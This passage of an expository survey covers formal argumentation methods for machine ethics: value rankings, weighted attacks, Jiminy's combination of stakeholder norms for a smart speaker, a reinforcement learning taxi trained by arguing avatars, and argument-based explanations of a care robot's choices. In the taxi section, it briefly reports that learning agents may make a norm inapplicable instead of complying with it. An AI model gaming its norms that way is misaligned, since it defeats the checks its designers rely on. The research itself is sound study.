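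### Arguments that attack attacks

Modgil and Bench-Capon, in *Integrating Object and Meta-Level Value Based Argumentation*, make the ranking itself a subject of argument. They introduce the idea with a disagreement about the weather in London:

- A: It will be dry, because the BBC forecast sunshine.
- B: It will be wet, because CNN forecast rain.
- C: The BBC is more trustworthy than CNN.
- C′: Statistics show that CNN is more accurate than the BBC.
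- E: Statistics are a more rigorous basis for the comparison than instinct.

A and B attack each other. C is a reason why B's attack on A should fail, so the arrow from C points at the arrow from B to A. C does not contradict B itself, since the less trustworthy forecaster may be right today. Likewise, C′ is a reason why A's attack on B should fail, so its arrow points at the arrow from A to B. C and C′ express opposite preferences, so they attack each other. E points at the arrow from C to C′ and removes it, so C′ defeats C and B defeats A. The accepted set is {B, C′, E}, though the paper misprints C′ as D.

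Formally, they add to Dung's arguments and attacks R a third set, D, whose members are attacks on attacks. The definition of defeat becomes:

x defeats y relative to a set S if (x, y) ∈ R and there is no z in S for which (z, (x, y)) ∈ D.

So whether one argument defeats another depends on which preferences are already in S.

Rankings of values fit into this scheme on three levels. In the supplier case without (c), the argument for reporting (a) and the argument for confidentiality (b) attack each other on the first level. On the second level, "life outranks confidentiality" attacks the arrow from (b) to (a), "confidentiality outranks life" attacks the arrow from (a) to (b), and these two preferences attack each other. The third level contains an argument that represents an audience. If that audience ranks life first, its argument attacks the arrow from "confidentiality outranks life" to "life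 outranks confidentiality", and (a) survives.

The verdict is the same as before, but people can now add arguments on the upper levels. A manager could argue that life should rank higher because it is a more basic need, and a colleague could answer that Maslow was only describing what motivates people. The original framework takes an audience's ranking as given, so it cannot represent this exchange.

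Modgil and Bench-Capon also show how to turn such a hierarchy into an ordinary Dung graph. Each attack of x on y becomes a chain in which x attacks "x is not acceptable", which attacks "x defeats y", which attacks y. A preference that blocks the original attack becomes an argument against "x defeats y". The usual definition of a preferred extension then applies, and the accepted original arguments are the same as before.

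With the graph in this form, a ranking can emerge from a debate. Modgil and Bench-Capon cite Searle's view that preferences are more often a product of practical reasoning than an input to it. Sometimes the debate shows that nobody needs a ranking. Suppose argument x promotes life, arguments y and z promote property, y attacks x, z attacks y and x attacks z. Someone defending x against y can begin by claiming that life outranks property. The opponent's only answer is that property outranks life. The defender then withdraws the claim and uses z to defeat y. The opponent can't use x to defeat z after saying that property outranks life, so the defender has saved x without committing to any ranking.

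Justifying a ranking of values can lead to a regress. A preference between arguments needs a reason, someone may prefer a rival reason, and that preference needs a reason too. If the modeller puts every possible audience on the third level, each attacks all the others and produces its own preferred extension, so the manager again has a separate verdict for every ranking. Modgil and Bench-Capon suggest arguing at a fourth level about which audience to prefer, but the same conflict can arise there. In their definition, a hierarchy has a top level, and nothing attacks the attacks between arguments at that level.

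The regress therefore continues upwards until the modeller stops adding levels. Adding levels can still resolve a disagreement, because people who disagree on one level may agree on the next. Two people who trust different broadcasters may both respect statistics, which is enough to settle what weather they should expect. Managers who disagree about how to rank life and confidentiality might agree that the firm should follow the ranking in its published code of conduct. If they also disagree about that, and about every reason offered for it, further levels will only record the disagreement in more detail.

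### Ranking whole cases

Some designers would rather measure how much each consideration matters. In *Formalizing value-guided argumentation for ethical systems design*, Verheij (2016) connects rankings with numbers by ranking "cases", which are descriptions of how things might turn out. The cases must be consistent and mutually exclusive, and the ranking must cover all of them but may contain ties. An argument from P to Q is presumptively valid if Q is true in at least one of the highest-ranked cases in which P is true.

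Verheij's example is a driver who values speed and safety and cannot maximise both. There are three cases:

1. The driver drives and maximises speed.
2. The driver drives and maximises safety.
3. The driver does not drive.

If case 2 ranks above case 1, the argument "I am driving, so I should maximise safety" is valid and the same argument for speed is not. If case 1 ranks higher, only the argument for speed is valid. If the two rank equally, both arguments are valid, but "I am driving, so I should maximise speed and safety" is not, because no case contains both.

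This approach works well for the case of the clerk on the swivel chair. The designer can rank reporting above keeping quiet when the danger is serious, and keeping quiet above reporting when it is slight, without having to follow a general ranking of life and confidentiality. The drawback, as with a value split into many grades, is that the ranking no longer explains the choice.

Verheij's companion paper, *Formalizing correct evidential reasoning with arguments, scenarios and probabilities*, proves that numbers can represent any ranking of this kind, with a higher number for a higher-ranked case. Dividing each number by the total gives figures that obey the laws of probability. If safe driving gets 3, fast driving 2 and staying at home 1, the total is 6 and the figures are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The companion paper is about criminal evidence, where it makes sense to read such figures as probabilities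 of what happened. In the driving example they can only express preference, since preferring safe driving does not make it more likely.

The numbers also convey only a ranking, so the ratios between them have no meaning. Starting with 30, 2 and 1 would give 10/11, 2/33 and 1/33, which represent the same ranking but make safe driving fifteen times as good as fast driving, instead of one and a half times as good.

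This matters when there are several reasons on one side. Suppose the only reason to report the supplier is to protect life, while confidentiality, the candour of the staff and the job of whoever wrote the messages all count against it. A manager ranks the four in that order. Weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 fit this ranking, and the three reasons for silence then total 6 and outweigh life. Weights of 10, 3, 2 and 1 fit it equally well, but then life outweighs the other three. So the ranking of single reasons doesn't determine whether weaker ones can together outweigh a stronger one. Verheij's model rightly requires the manager to compare the whole case in which the assistant reports with the whole case in which it stays silent, but that comparison is what the manager wanted help with.

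### Weights and a budget

In their example of a care robot and a patient who refuses medication, Baldi and colleagues give numerical weights to the facts but deliberately give none to the principles of beneficence and respect for autonomy. A separate program calculates the risk of physical harm from ratings of factors such as the patient's severe condition and reduced mental capacity. The example puts this risk at 7 on a scale of 10. The refusal gets a 9 because the patient is very reluctant.

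In their implementation, an argument is as strong as the weakest item it relies on. The principles have infinite weight, so they never lower the result:

- Giving the medication: min(7, ∞) = 7
- Withholding it: min(9, ∞) = 9
- The attack on autonomy, which uses the case for giving and the refusal: min(7, 9) = 7
- The attack on beneficence, which uses the case for withholding and the risk: min(9, 7) = 7

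The user then sets an inconsistency budget, the amount of conflict they are willing to overlook. With a budget of 0, both attacks count and there are two stable extensions, one for each principle. With a budget of 7, the user can also ignore both attacks and keep both principles. That extension supports both giving the medication and withholding it, so the robot can't act on it. Baldi and colleagues therefore compare the actions, and since 9 is more than 7, they recommend withholding the medication, though only slightly. A human operator can overrule this recommendation.

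The attacks could not have broken the tie, because each of them uses both facts and so they always have equal weight, whatever the numbers are. The result depends on comparing 9, which measures reluctance, with 7, which measures danger, and it is not clear what that comparison means. Putting them on one scale assumes that a point of reluctance matters as much as a point of danger, which is itself a ranking of autonomy and beneficence. The example also counts the patient's reduced mental capacity only as increasing the risk. Many doctors would say that it makes the refusal less authoritative, which might lower the 9 to 7 or below and remove the recommendation.

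### Whether weak reasons add up

In *Is Practical Reasoning Presumptive?*, Kock argues that proposals people debate normally have several good reasons on both sides. To decide, people have to assess all of these reasons together, which he thinks is necessarily partly subjective. A formal method may hide this subjective element in its arithmetic.

The implementation by Baldi and colleagues compares only the heaviest ignored attack with the user's budget. Suppose that three separate objections to giving the medication have weights of 4, 5 and 6, and that the budget is 7. The user can ignore all three because the heaviest weighs 6, and could ignore a hundred such objections as long as none weighed more than 7. If the weights were added up, the total would be 15 and at least one objection would have to stay.

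When they introduce earlier work on weighted attacks, Baldi and colleagues describe a version that adds the weights. Three arguments attack one another in a circle: *a* attacks *b* with weight 2, *b* attacks *c* with weight 1, and *c* attacks *a* with weight 4. With a budget of 3, the user can ignore the first two attacks, whose weights add up to 3. Only the attack on *a* remains, so *b* and *c* survive (the paper gives *a* and *b*, which must be a slip). With a budget of 2, the user could not ignore both attacks under addition, but could if only the heaviest attack counted. The general definition allows different operations, and Baldi and colleagues say they are working on others.

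Bench-Capon's value-based framework gives the same answer as taking the maximum, but for a different reason. If life ranks above confidentiality, candour and employment, each of the three attacks on the case for reporting fails, and attacks that fail separately also fail together. Someone who chooses a strict ranking for its simplicity therefore accepts that no number of lesser reasons can outweigh a greater one. This may be right when life is weighed against small inconveniences, but it is hard to believe for most pairs of values. For example, a manager might rank confidentiality above convenience and still think a trivial breach of confidence is justified if it spares a thousand people a wasted journey.

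Simply adding the weights of objections can count the same harm twice, because two objections may describe one harm. For example, one person may say that reporting will frighten the staff, and another that it will make them less candid. Even when the harms are distinct, Marcos-Vidal and colleagues would not let many people's minor complaints outweigh one person's serious one.

It seems clear that several weak reasons can sometimes outweigh a strong one, at least when they are independent and not too much weaker. None of these methods shows when that happens. The designer decides it by choosing a maximum, a sum or a strict ranking, and should try more than one of these before trusting a verdict that depends on the choice.

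### Who sets the weights

In the example of the care robot, experts write the rules. The program that estimates the risk has its own rules, which somebody also had to write. Either the modellers or that program sets how much weight the refusal gets. The programmers choose the minimum and the maximum, and the user sets the budget. Any of these people could change the recommendation or the range of options without thinking of it as a moral decision.

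*Value-Based Reasoning in ASPIC+* (2024) instead gives each agent its own weights. An agent associates values with statements, and builds its arguments only from statements compatible with its values as it weighs them. Disagreements can then be traced to differences in values. This avoids imposing one set of weights on everybody, but an assistant that acts for several people still has to choose one action. Bench-Capon and Modgil also see a danger in giving every agent the same ranking, because this would impose the designer's view of morality, though within limits set by what society has decided. They think some diversity among agents may be useful.

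The patient does not set any of the robot's numbers. A patient might believe that nobody should medicate them against their will, however great the risk. The formalism can represent this belief with an infinite weight, but somebody else would have to enter it.

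## Combining the norms of several parties

The patient in that example has views about medication but no way to put them into the robot. With Jiminy, Liao and colleagues have each stakeholder supply norms before the device goes into service, because nobody could consult them all about every decision. Each stakeholder's norms form an "avatar", which a program uses to build arguments on that stakeholder's behalf. The stakeholders don't have to agree on a ranking of values, and Jiminy ranks the stakeholders themselves only when their arguments leave a dilemma unresolved.

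### Three kinds of norm

A regulative norm states what someone ought to do in certain circumstances, such as keeping a client's information confidential. A permissive norm makes an exception, such as allowing disclosure when the client is a threat to themselves or others. A constitutive norm states what counts as what. For example, a signature counts as a contract if it is on a document that sets out the terms, but not if it is on a blank sheet.

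All three kinds of norm appear in the supplier case. Argument (b) uses a regulative norm about confidential mail, and (c) uses a permissive norm that allows disclosure when there is serious danger. To apply the permissive norm, the assistant also needs a constitutive norm under which falsified tests on parts in use count as serious danger. The firm and the regulator could disagree about this constitutive norm even if they agreed about every message in the mail.

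Liao and colleagues call such a disagreement a normative conflict, and use "moral dilemma" only for a clash between obligations. A normative conflict can lead to a moral dilemma. If one parent thinks an overheard remark counts as blasphemy and the other doesn't, only the parent who thinks so has a reason to call the police.

The program combines these norms with the facts the device has observed. When two arguments conflict, observed facts outrank classifications and obligations, while classifications and permissions outrank obligations. Like Bench-Capon's rule that facts come first, this ranking is partly meant to prevent wishful thinking. For example, if a company ought to register but hasn't, the program cannot treat it as registered and conclude that it is doing business legally.

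### A speaker that overhears a threat

Suppose a smart speaker collects data about the people who use it, and the data point to a danger in which many people could die. The stakeholders are the law, the household and the manufacturer, and each supplies two norms:

- The law: a device must comply with the law, and a company that does business legally in Norway must comply with the GDPR, the European data protection regulation.
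- The household: a device that collects user data should protect its users' privacy, and a device with information about a grave danger to society should report it to the authorities.
- The manufacturer: a device that detects such a danger should collect data without users' explicit permission, and being a registered company in Norway counts as doing business legally there.

The norm about registration is constitutive and the other five are regulative. The manufacturer is registered in Norway. The designers also list which conclusions conflict, and this list is the same for all the stakeholders.

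The program first works out what each stakeholder's norms support on their own. The law's norms yield an argument for complying with the law (Law). The household's norms yield one argument for protecting privacy (Privacy) and another for reporting the threat (Report). The designers list Privacy as counting against Report but not vice versa, so the household's norms favour only Privacy. The manufacturer's norms yield an argument for collecting data without permission (Collect). Law, Privacy and Collect all conflict with one another, so every pair of stakeholders faces a dilemma.

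Jiminy then takes up to three steps, each of which changes the graph differently. The table lists only arguments about what the speaker should do.

| Step | Change to the graph | Preferred extensions |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the arguments | Adds attacks: Law and Privacy on each other, Collect and Privacy on each other, Collect on Law | {Collect, Report} and {Privacy} |
| Pool the norms | Adds the argument GDPR; GDPR and Collect attack each other | {Law, Report, GDPR}, {Collect, Report} and {Privacy, GDPR} |
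| Rank the stakeholders | Removes the attacks of Privacy on Law, Collect on Law and Collect on GDPR; adds an attack of Law on Collect | {Law, Report, GDPR} |

When the program puts all the arguments in one graph, Law is no longer accepted. Collect attacks Law, and the only argument that attacks Collect is Privacy, which also conflicts with Law. Report is accepted again in one extension because Collect defeats Privacy there. The speaker can either collect data and report the threat, or protect privacy and report nothing.

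So far, each argument has used only one stakeholder's norms. The law's norm about the GDPR applies to companies that do business legally in Norway, but it has had no effect because the law's other norm doesn't determine which companies those are. Combining the GDPR norm with the manufacturer's norm about registration, which does determine this, yields an argument that the device must comply with the GDPR. The manufacturer has therefore supplied a premise for an argument against its own policy. The new argument attacks Collect, which also makes Law defensible again.

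Liao and colleagues admit that pooling makes this case worse by raising the number of conflicting pairs of obligations from two to five. But pooling also creates the option that Jiminy finally recommends, which nobody could have defended before.

A variation on the example replaces the law's norm about the GDPR with a permission for companies doing business legally in Norway not to protect users' privacy. Pooling the norms then resolves the dilemma. According to the article, this permission defeats both Privacy and Collect, so the speaker should comply with the law and report the threat. It is hard to see why a permission to neglect privacy should count against collecting data without consent. If it defeated only Privacy, the one remaining extension would contain Collect and Report, and the speaker would collect the data as well as report the threat.

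### Ranking the stakeholders

In the original example, the dilemma remains after pooling, so Jiminy turns to rules about which stakeholder takes priority in which circumstances. There are three:

- If the device collects data, the law outranks the manufacturer.
- If there may be a critical danger, the law outranks the household.
- If there is no such danger, the household outranks the law.

The speaker collects data and has detected a danger, so the law outranks the other two stakeholders. No argument therefore defeats Law, and Law defeats Privacy and Collect. Once Privacy is defeated, no argument remains against Report. Jiminy recommends that the speaker comply with the law, comply with the GDPR and report the threat. The speaker should not protect the users' privacy or collect data without their permission.

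A device that complies with the GDPR while refusing to protect privacy is strange, since protecting privacy is much of what the GDPR is for. This happens because the designers' list of conflicts makes "protect privacy" incompatible with "comply with the law" but compatible with "comply with the GDPR". Without the danger, the same list and rules would have the device protect privacy, comply with the GDPR and reject the general obligation to comply with the law. Liao and colleagues say they want to build a system in which stakeholders can state and discuss their recommendations, not to settle this particular dilemma. Still, no stakeholder wrote the list of conflicts, and it needs as much scrutiny as the stakeholders' norms.

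To keep the example short, Liao and colleagues also treat the danger as an observed fact, but they note that the stakeholders could instead use constitutive norms to argue about whether the data amount to a threat. Such an argument would be essential in the supplier case, because (d) and (e) are about whether the messages and the laboratory report establish falsification.

Jiminy doesn't have to go through every step. For sensitive applications, the stakeholders might agree to stop as soon as no dilemma remains, which avoids favouring any of them unless necessary. A self-driving car might go through as many steps as it can before it has to act. Liao and colleagues expect that later steps will generally give better recommendations, because they take more arguments into account. An early agreement may therefore exist only because an objection that would appear after pooling has not yet been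 raised. If a dilemma remains after all three steps, Jiminy can leave the device free to choose, or pass on the obligations from a largest group of extensions that don't conflict.

### Who writes the ranking

The 2023 article takes the ranking rules as given and says that their source depends on the application. Yet a single rule can determine what the speaker does. If the household outranked the law even when there was a danger, nothing would defeat Privacy, and Privacy would defeat Report. The speaker would then protect its users' privacy, comply with the GDPR and tell nobody about the threat.

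Liao and colleagues do not want a fixed order in which, say, the law always comes before the manufacturer. They compare the stakeholders to countries in international law, which are autonomous and unranked. But a Jiminy has a single set of ranking rules, while each country has its own rules for cross-border cases. Stakeholders who disagree about the ranking rules have to settle the disagreement outside the system. In practice, the manufacturer seems most likely to write the rules, since it builds the device, but it is also one of the parties that the rules rank.

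Jiminy prevents one kind of abuse, in which a party gains priority merely by claiming it. Suppose the police have priority in life-threatening situations, and their norms classify an overheard quarrel as life-threatening, but the household has a norm that defeats this classification. The police cannot use their priority to win that dispute, because Jiminy requires the classification to survive counterarguments before any ranking applies.

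Another loophole remains because, under Jiminy's rules, permissions outrank obligations whoever wrote them, and the ranking of stakeholders applies only between arguments of the same kind. A manufacturer's permission to ignore privacy would therefore defeat a household's norm to protect it, even if the household ranked above the manufacturer. Giving permissions priority makes sense when a party is writing exceptions to its own rules, or when a higher authority permits something that a lower one would like to forbid, but it makes less sense between a company and its customers. The norms are public, so the household could object to the manufacturer's permission, but its own norm could not override that permission.

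Liao and colleagues also consider giving users a switch that turns Jiminy off, so that it no longer constrains the device. The switch would protect users from a bad ranking, but it would also give whoever controls it the highest rank in practice.

### Taking a vote instead

Although voting would let the stakeholders avoid ranking one another, Liao and colleagues reject majority rule because they want an agreement based on the stakeholders' reasons. The stakeholders may not know one another's views, so they also need an explanation of the result.

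*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Luxembourg that builds on Jiminy, gives a fuller reason. If each stakeholder judged the situation separately and the majority won, a stakeholder with a very relevant argument could not share it with the others, whose minds it might have changed.

*Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019), which presents an earlier version of Jiminy, describes a smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana and can alert the police, alert only the parents, or do nothing. The family's norms favour telling the parents and not the police. The manufacturer's norm is not to report customers to the police unless the law requires it. The law requires the house to call the police. If the manufacturer didn't know the local law, a vote would go two to one against calling. Once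 it learned what the law required, its exception would apply, and a second vote could go two to one in favour.

Voting also requires someone to decide how many voters there are. A household might have one vote or four, and the law might have one vote or separate votes for the police and the data protection authority. This matters less in an argument graph, because adding a second copy of an argument, with the same attacks, does not make the first any stronger.

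These are good reasons to exchange arguments before voting, but weaker reasons not to vote on a dilemma that remains afterwards. Jiminy's final step can let one stakeholder prevail over all the others, under rules that stakeholder may have written. A vote at that stage would count everyone equally and be open to people who can't or won't explain their reasons. But a household and a manufacturer could together outvote the law.

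### Advisers for a machine that learns

Jiminy recommends actions to a device but doesn't change how the device learns. Alcaraz connects avatars to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The thesis compares such an agent to Pinocchio, who will do anything that brings a reward.

Several obstacles make Jiminy hard to use for this as it stands. It reasons before each action while the device is running, which takes a lot of computing power. It can't learn from what happens next, so it may approve an action that makes a worse violation unavoidable later. The device also has to store every stakeholder's norms, which others might then read or alter. Manufacturers may not want to reveal how their products work or what they have agreed with their partners, and Alcaraz expects such stakeholders to disclose as little as possible.

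The alternative design, called π-NoCCHIO, moves the arguing to the training period. After each action by the agent:

1. A program translates the agent's situation into facts, such as "on the road" or "in service".
2. Each avatar's constitutive norms turn those facts into arguments about whether a given norm applies.
3. A component called the judge combines the avatars' arguments into one graph for each norm, in which the norm is itself an argument, and computes the grounded extension.
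4. If the norm is in the extension and the agent hasn't complied with it, the judge sends the agent a signal of −1. Otherwise it sends 0.

Suppose a taxi stops on a road where a norm forbids stopping. The taxi company's avatar supplies the argument that taxis need to pick up customers, which attacks the norm. The police avatar supplies the argument that there is a parking place nearby, which attacks the taxi company's exception. So the norm applies, and the taxi has violated it. If the avatars' arguments leave a norm undecided, a ranking of the avatars can settle it, and if that fails too, the judge records no violation. This default favours the agent, which may be reasonable for parking but is less so for norms that protect lives.

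The agent keeps two estimates for each action *a* in each situation *s*. Q_R(*s*, *a*) is the reward it can expect from then on, and Q_V(*s*, *a*) is the number of violations it can expect, written as a negative number. Suppose a customer is waiting by the road in a city with a speed limit of 50 kilometres per hour, and there is a parking place nearby:

| Action | Q_R | Q_V |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | −1 |
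| Drive at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive at 70 km/h | 80 | −1 |

The agent keeps only the actions with the highest Q_V, which are driving at 30 and driving at 50. From these it picks the one with the higher Q_R, so it drives to the parking place at 50. Alcaraz warns against combining the two estimates into one score, because a large enough reward could then outweigh any fixed penalty. Ranking compliance strictly first has the usual drawback that the agent will give up any amount of reward to avoid a slightly higher risk of violation. A second version of the agent therefore tolerates a set margin of expected violations.

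In the basic version, all norms count equally, so crossing a corner of pavement is as bad as speeding, but designers can give the norms different weights.

Once training is over, the designers can remove the avatars, which keeps the stakeholders' norms private, and investigators can reconnect them after an accident. However, adding a norm then requires retraining the agent. An operator can still switch some existing norms on or off if the agent has trained with that option. Liao and colleagues defend Jiminy partly on the ground that stakeholders may change during a device's lifetime, and a trained agent without avatars is much less able to adapt to such changes.

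### The taxi experiments

Alcaraz tested the design on a simulated taxi on a ten-by-ten grid. The taxi earned 100 points for delivering a passenger and lost one point for each step, or half a point if it drove fast. Norms prohibited driving on the pavement, speeding and stopping on the road. Avatars represented the taxi company and the police. One passenger waited on the road. Another could be picked up at a parking place, but the taxi lost five points for the customer's extra walk.

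Training took two million steps, or about ten minutes on an ordinary processor. The taxi quickly learned to avoid violations, and its final score was 77, two points below the best possible score without a violation. It lost those points because it couldn't predict when the time of day would change, which affected whether it was in service and therefore whether it could stop.

In a second version, waiting carried no penalty until the taxi had a passenger, and picking one up earned a bonus. The taxi reached the highest possible score, 140.5, with no violations. Early in training, its average reward fell along with its violations, because it first learned not to pick up the passenger on the road and only later discovered the one at the parking place.

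The third version tested human intervention. A simulated operator had a 10 per cent chance of enforcing the speed limit even when an exception applied, and the taxi learned to obey. The last version offered a short cut across one square of pavement. An agent that could tolerate one violation took it and earned more reward than the strict agent, which didn't.

These results are encouraging, but they mostly check that the parts work together. The graph for the pavement norm contains only the norm, and the other two contain three and four arguments. A programmer could have replaced each graph with a line or two of ordinary code. The experiments compare the strict agent with the tolerant one but compare neither with an agent that has no avatars, so they don't show that arguing avatars make a taxi behave better. Larger graphs would be fast enough to use, since computing the grounded extension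 of a graph with 2,000 arguments and 13,000 attacks took about six milliseconds. Alcaraz also found that agents may learn to make a norm inapplicable instead of complying with it.

### Extracting arguments from data

A manufacturer may be able to pay experts to write its avatar, but a household probably can't. Alcaraz therefore developed ARIA, an algorithm that builds a graph from records of past decisions. A person still has to identify the norm, and ARIA looks for its exceptions. One argument in the graph represents the decision, and the others represent features of the situation. ARIA starts with the decision alone and searches for a better graph by adding one attack at a time. It favours graphs that predict more of the recorded decisions and breaks ties by favouring those with fewer attacks. To predict a new decision, it removes the features that are absent and checks whether the decision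 is in the grounded extension.

The test used six standard datasets, which mostly concern medical diagnosis and the classification of things like flowers and wines. The baseline was a support vector machine, a common method of classification that produces no arguments. These are the average percentages of correct predictions over ten runs:

| Dataset | Baseline | ARIA |
|---|---|---|
| Votes in Congress | 95.6 | 95.7 |
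| Breast cancer | 95.1 | 94.4 |
| Heart disease | 57.8 | 79.3 |
| Irises | 96.0 | 93.3 |
| Wines | 99.1 | 91.7 |
| Thyroid disease | 93.5 | 94.3 |

Across the six datasets, ARIA averages 91.5 per cent and the baseline 89.5, but ARIA's lead comes entirely from the heart disease dataset. On the other five, the baseline averages 95.9 per cent and ARIA 93.9. Two variants of ARIA, one that can use the absence of a feature and one that allows arguments to support each other, average nearly the same as ARIA. A graph that people can read and correct may justify losing a couple of percentage points.

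High accuracy doesn't show that the graph contains anyone's actual reasons. Alcaraz also applied ARIA and the variant with support to 200 decisions about whom an autonomous car should spare. Both predicted 98.4 per cent of the test cases correctly, but from different graphs. In the variant's graph, nothing could override the fact that the people spared were crossing legally, whereas in ARIA's graph a difference in the number of children could override it. A stakeholder might accept one of these principles and reject the other, and no one could tell which from the data.

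Records of behaviour also don't distinguish exceptions to a norm from breaches of it. If drivers often speed when they are late, ARIA may infer that lateness is an exception to the speed limit, though many of those drivers would admit that they were breaking it.

### Unforeseen situations and missing people

Jiminy first checks whether the situation meets the conditions of any stakeholder's norm. If not, the device follows its ordinary program, so the stakeholders have to foresee which situations will be morally sensitive. Liao and colleagues accept this limit. They reply that people also sometimes discover only afterwards that they acted wrongly, and that designers can add norms just as legislators amend laws.

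This reply is partly right, but people can often tell that something is wrong before they have a rule for it. If the smart speaker hears a visitor fall and stop answering, but none of its norms mention falls, it will go on playing music. It will have no record that a moral question arose, so its designers may never learn that they need another norm.

Liao and colleagues give two reasons for using Jiminy even if the stakeholders can foresee the situations and could settle every conflict before the device goes on sale. Stakeholders can be added or removed later, and each decision can be traced to the stakeholders who supported it. This is an advantage for a speaker that may stay in a house for years and change owners.

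People with no avatar are worse off, because no stakeholder's norms have to cover them. The household's privacy norm protects the speaker's users, who may not include a visitor whose voice the speaker records. A person under suspicion has no avatar either, and might have an innocent explanation. Designers could add an avatar for visitors or the public, but someone would have to write its norms without knowing whom it would represent.

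The people endangered by the threat have no avatar in the example. The only argument for warning the authorities comes from the household, but the household's own privacy norm initially defeats it. The argument for warning survives because the law's argument defeats the privacy norm. If the household had not included a norm about reporting dangers, the speaker would have complied with the law and the GDPR and warned nobody. No ranking of the stakeholders could have changed that, because a ranking only affects which existing arguments win.

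## Explaining a machine's decision by its arguments

If Jiminy recommends that a smart speaker alert the police, the household will probably want to know why. An explainer can answer from the argument graph behind the recommendation, by naming the accepted argument for the action and showing how other accepted arguments counter each attack on it.

In the supplier case, the assistant should report because people are in danger (a). The limit on confidentiality (c) counters the objection from confidentiality (b), and the laboratory report (e) counters the doubt about the evidence (d). No argument attacks (c) or (e), so the explanation needs no further arguments.

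*Argumentative XAI*, a survey of explainable AI by Čyras, Rago and colleagues (2021), calls this structure a dispute tree. The argument that needs explaining is at the root, attackers and defenders alternate below it, and the branches end in arguments that nothing attacks. An explainer can also present the tree as a dialogue, or name a change that would reverse the result. For example, the case for reporting would fail without (e). This is probably the most useful explanation for the manager, who then knows to check whether the report is genuine. Giving only the extension {a, c, e} is shorter but omits the objections.

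### Why this and not that

People who ask why a machine did something often want to know why it didn't do something else. Borg and Bex (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions*, call the accepted argument the fact and the rejected alternative the foil. Their explanation consists of the accepted arguments that defend the fact, directly or indirectly, and also count against the foil in a way that no accepted argument counters.

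The defenders of (a) are (c), (e) and (a) itself, which attacks (b). If the manager asks why the assistant should report the supplier rather than dismiss the evidence as too weak, the answer is the laboratory report (e), because only (e) counts against (d). If the manager asks why the assistant shouldn't keep the firm's confidence, the answer is (a), (c) and (e). It includes (e) because (e) defeats (d), which would otherwise protect (b) from (a). When the questioner names no foil, Borg and Bex use all the arguments that directly attack the fact.

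One example is a modified version of a program that helps the Dutch police identify fraudulent web shops. A complaint normally leads to an investigation, and an investigation that finds a suspicious web address normally leads to the conclusion that the shop is fraudulent. A withdrawn complaint doesn't lead to an investigation unless the police already know the shop's owner. A suspicious address doesn't lead to the conclusion of fraud if the chamber of commerce has registered it, unless the chamber recently cancelled the registration. If someone asks why the shop is fraudulent even though the customer withdrew the complaint, the program can answer that the police know the owner.

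In the formal model, however, the arguments for and against the withdrawal attack each other, and so do those about the registration. The model has four preferred extensions, and the shop is fraudulent in only one. Any of the other three would give the owner an equally good explanation of the opposite result. An explainer should therefore make clear whether a conclusion holds in every extension or only in some. If the tie is moral, it may be better to present all the extensions. Baldi and colleagues want their care robot's program to clarify ethical conflicts for a person, not to resolve them in that person's place.

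### A robot with seven duties

The value-driven agent is a robot that assists an elderly person. Liao and colleagues, including the robot's developers Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, found a way to explain its decisions with arguments, even though the robot does not decide by building arguments.

The robot can charge its battery, remind the patient to take medication, engage a patient who has been still for too long, warn the patient that it will notify an overseer, notify the overseer, or return to the position where it waits for tasks. Its seven duties are to honour commitments, stay ready for work, minimise harm to the patient, maximise good to the patient, minimise non-interaction, respect the patient's autonomy, and prevent persistent immobility.

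Each action satisfies or violates each duty to some degree, from 2 (satisfies it a lot) to −2 (violates it a lot). A decision tree, built from examples that the project's ethicist supplied, works out these degrees from what the robot perceives. In one situation, it is time for the patient's medication, the robot has given a reminder, the patient has refused, and the battery is full. The degrees are then as follows, leaving out non-interaction and immobility, which are 0 throughout:

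| Action | Commitments | Readiness | Avoiding harm | Good | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Warn | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Wait for tasks | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The robot compares actions two at a time, using a principle learned by a program called GenEth. Ethicists considered pairs of actions and agreed which was better in each, and GenEth looked for a principle that fitted all their judgements. The resulting principle has ten clauses, each of which sets a minimum difference between two actions for every duty. One action is preferable to another if the differences meet all the minimums in at least one clause, and no clause favours the other action.

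Take warning and charging. With the duties in the order in which they were introduced, the differences and the minimums in clause 7 are:

warn − charge = (0, −1, 2, 0, 0, −1, 0)

clause 7 = (−1, −4, 1, −2, −4, −4, 0)

Each difference is at least as large as the minimum, so clause 7 favours warning, and no clause favours charging. Comparing the other actions in the same way gives the order warn, notify, wait, charge, engage, remind, so the robot warns the patient.

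A minimum of −4 imposes no limit, because no difference can be lower. So if an action is one degree better at avoiding harm and meets the clause's few other conditions, it is preferable no matter how badly it violates the patient's autonomy. The ethicists may not believe this. GenEth starts with every minimum at its lowest value and raises some of them until the principle no longer gives wrong answers about the training cases. The minimum for autonomy may be −4 only because no training case required a higher one.

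### From a sorted list to a graph

Liao and colleagues translate the robot's choice into assumption-based argumentation, in which arguments are deductions from assumptions that other arguments can attack. Let v(warn) be the assumption that the consequences of warning, as listed in the table, are acceptable. There are two kinds of rule:

- warn ← v(warn)
- ¬v(charge) ← clause 7, v(warn)

Under the first rule, the robot should warn if the consequences of warning are acceptable. Under the second, the consequences of charging are unacceptable if those of warning are acceptable and preferred under clause 7. An argument that uses the second rule attacks the argument for charging, because ¬v(charge) is the contrary of the assumption v(charge). Reminding and engaging satisfy no duty here, so no arguments support them.

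This produces ten arguments. Four support actions, and the other six use the consequences of one action to rule out another. The usual definitions all give the same single extension, which contains the argument for warning and three arguments by which warning rules out charging, notifying and waiting.

Liao and colleagues prove that this match holds in general. An action can come first in the robot's sorted list if and only if the argument for it belongs to at least one extension. If only one action can come first, there is a single extension, the grounded one, and it supports that action.

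The proof assumes that the principle orders the actions consistently. A learned principle might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A list could then begin with any of the three, but the graph would support none of them. GenEth does not rule this out, because it checks the principle only against the training cases.

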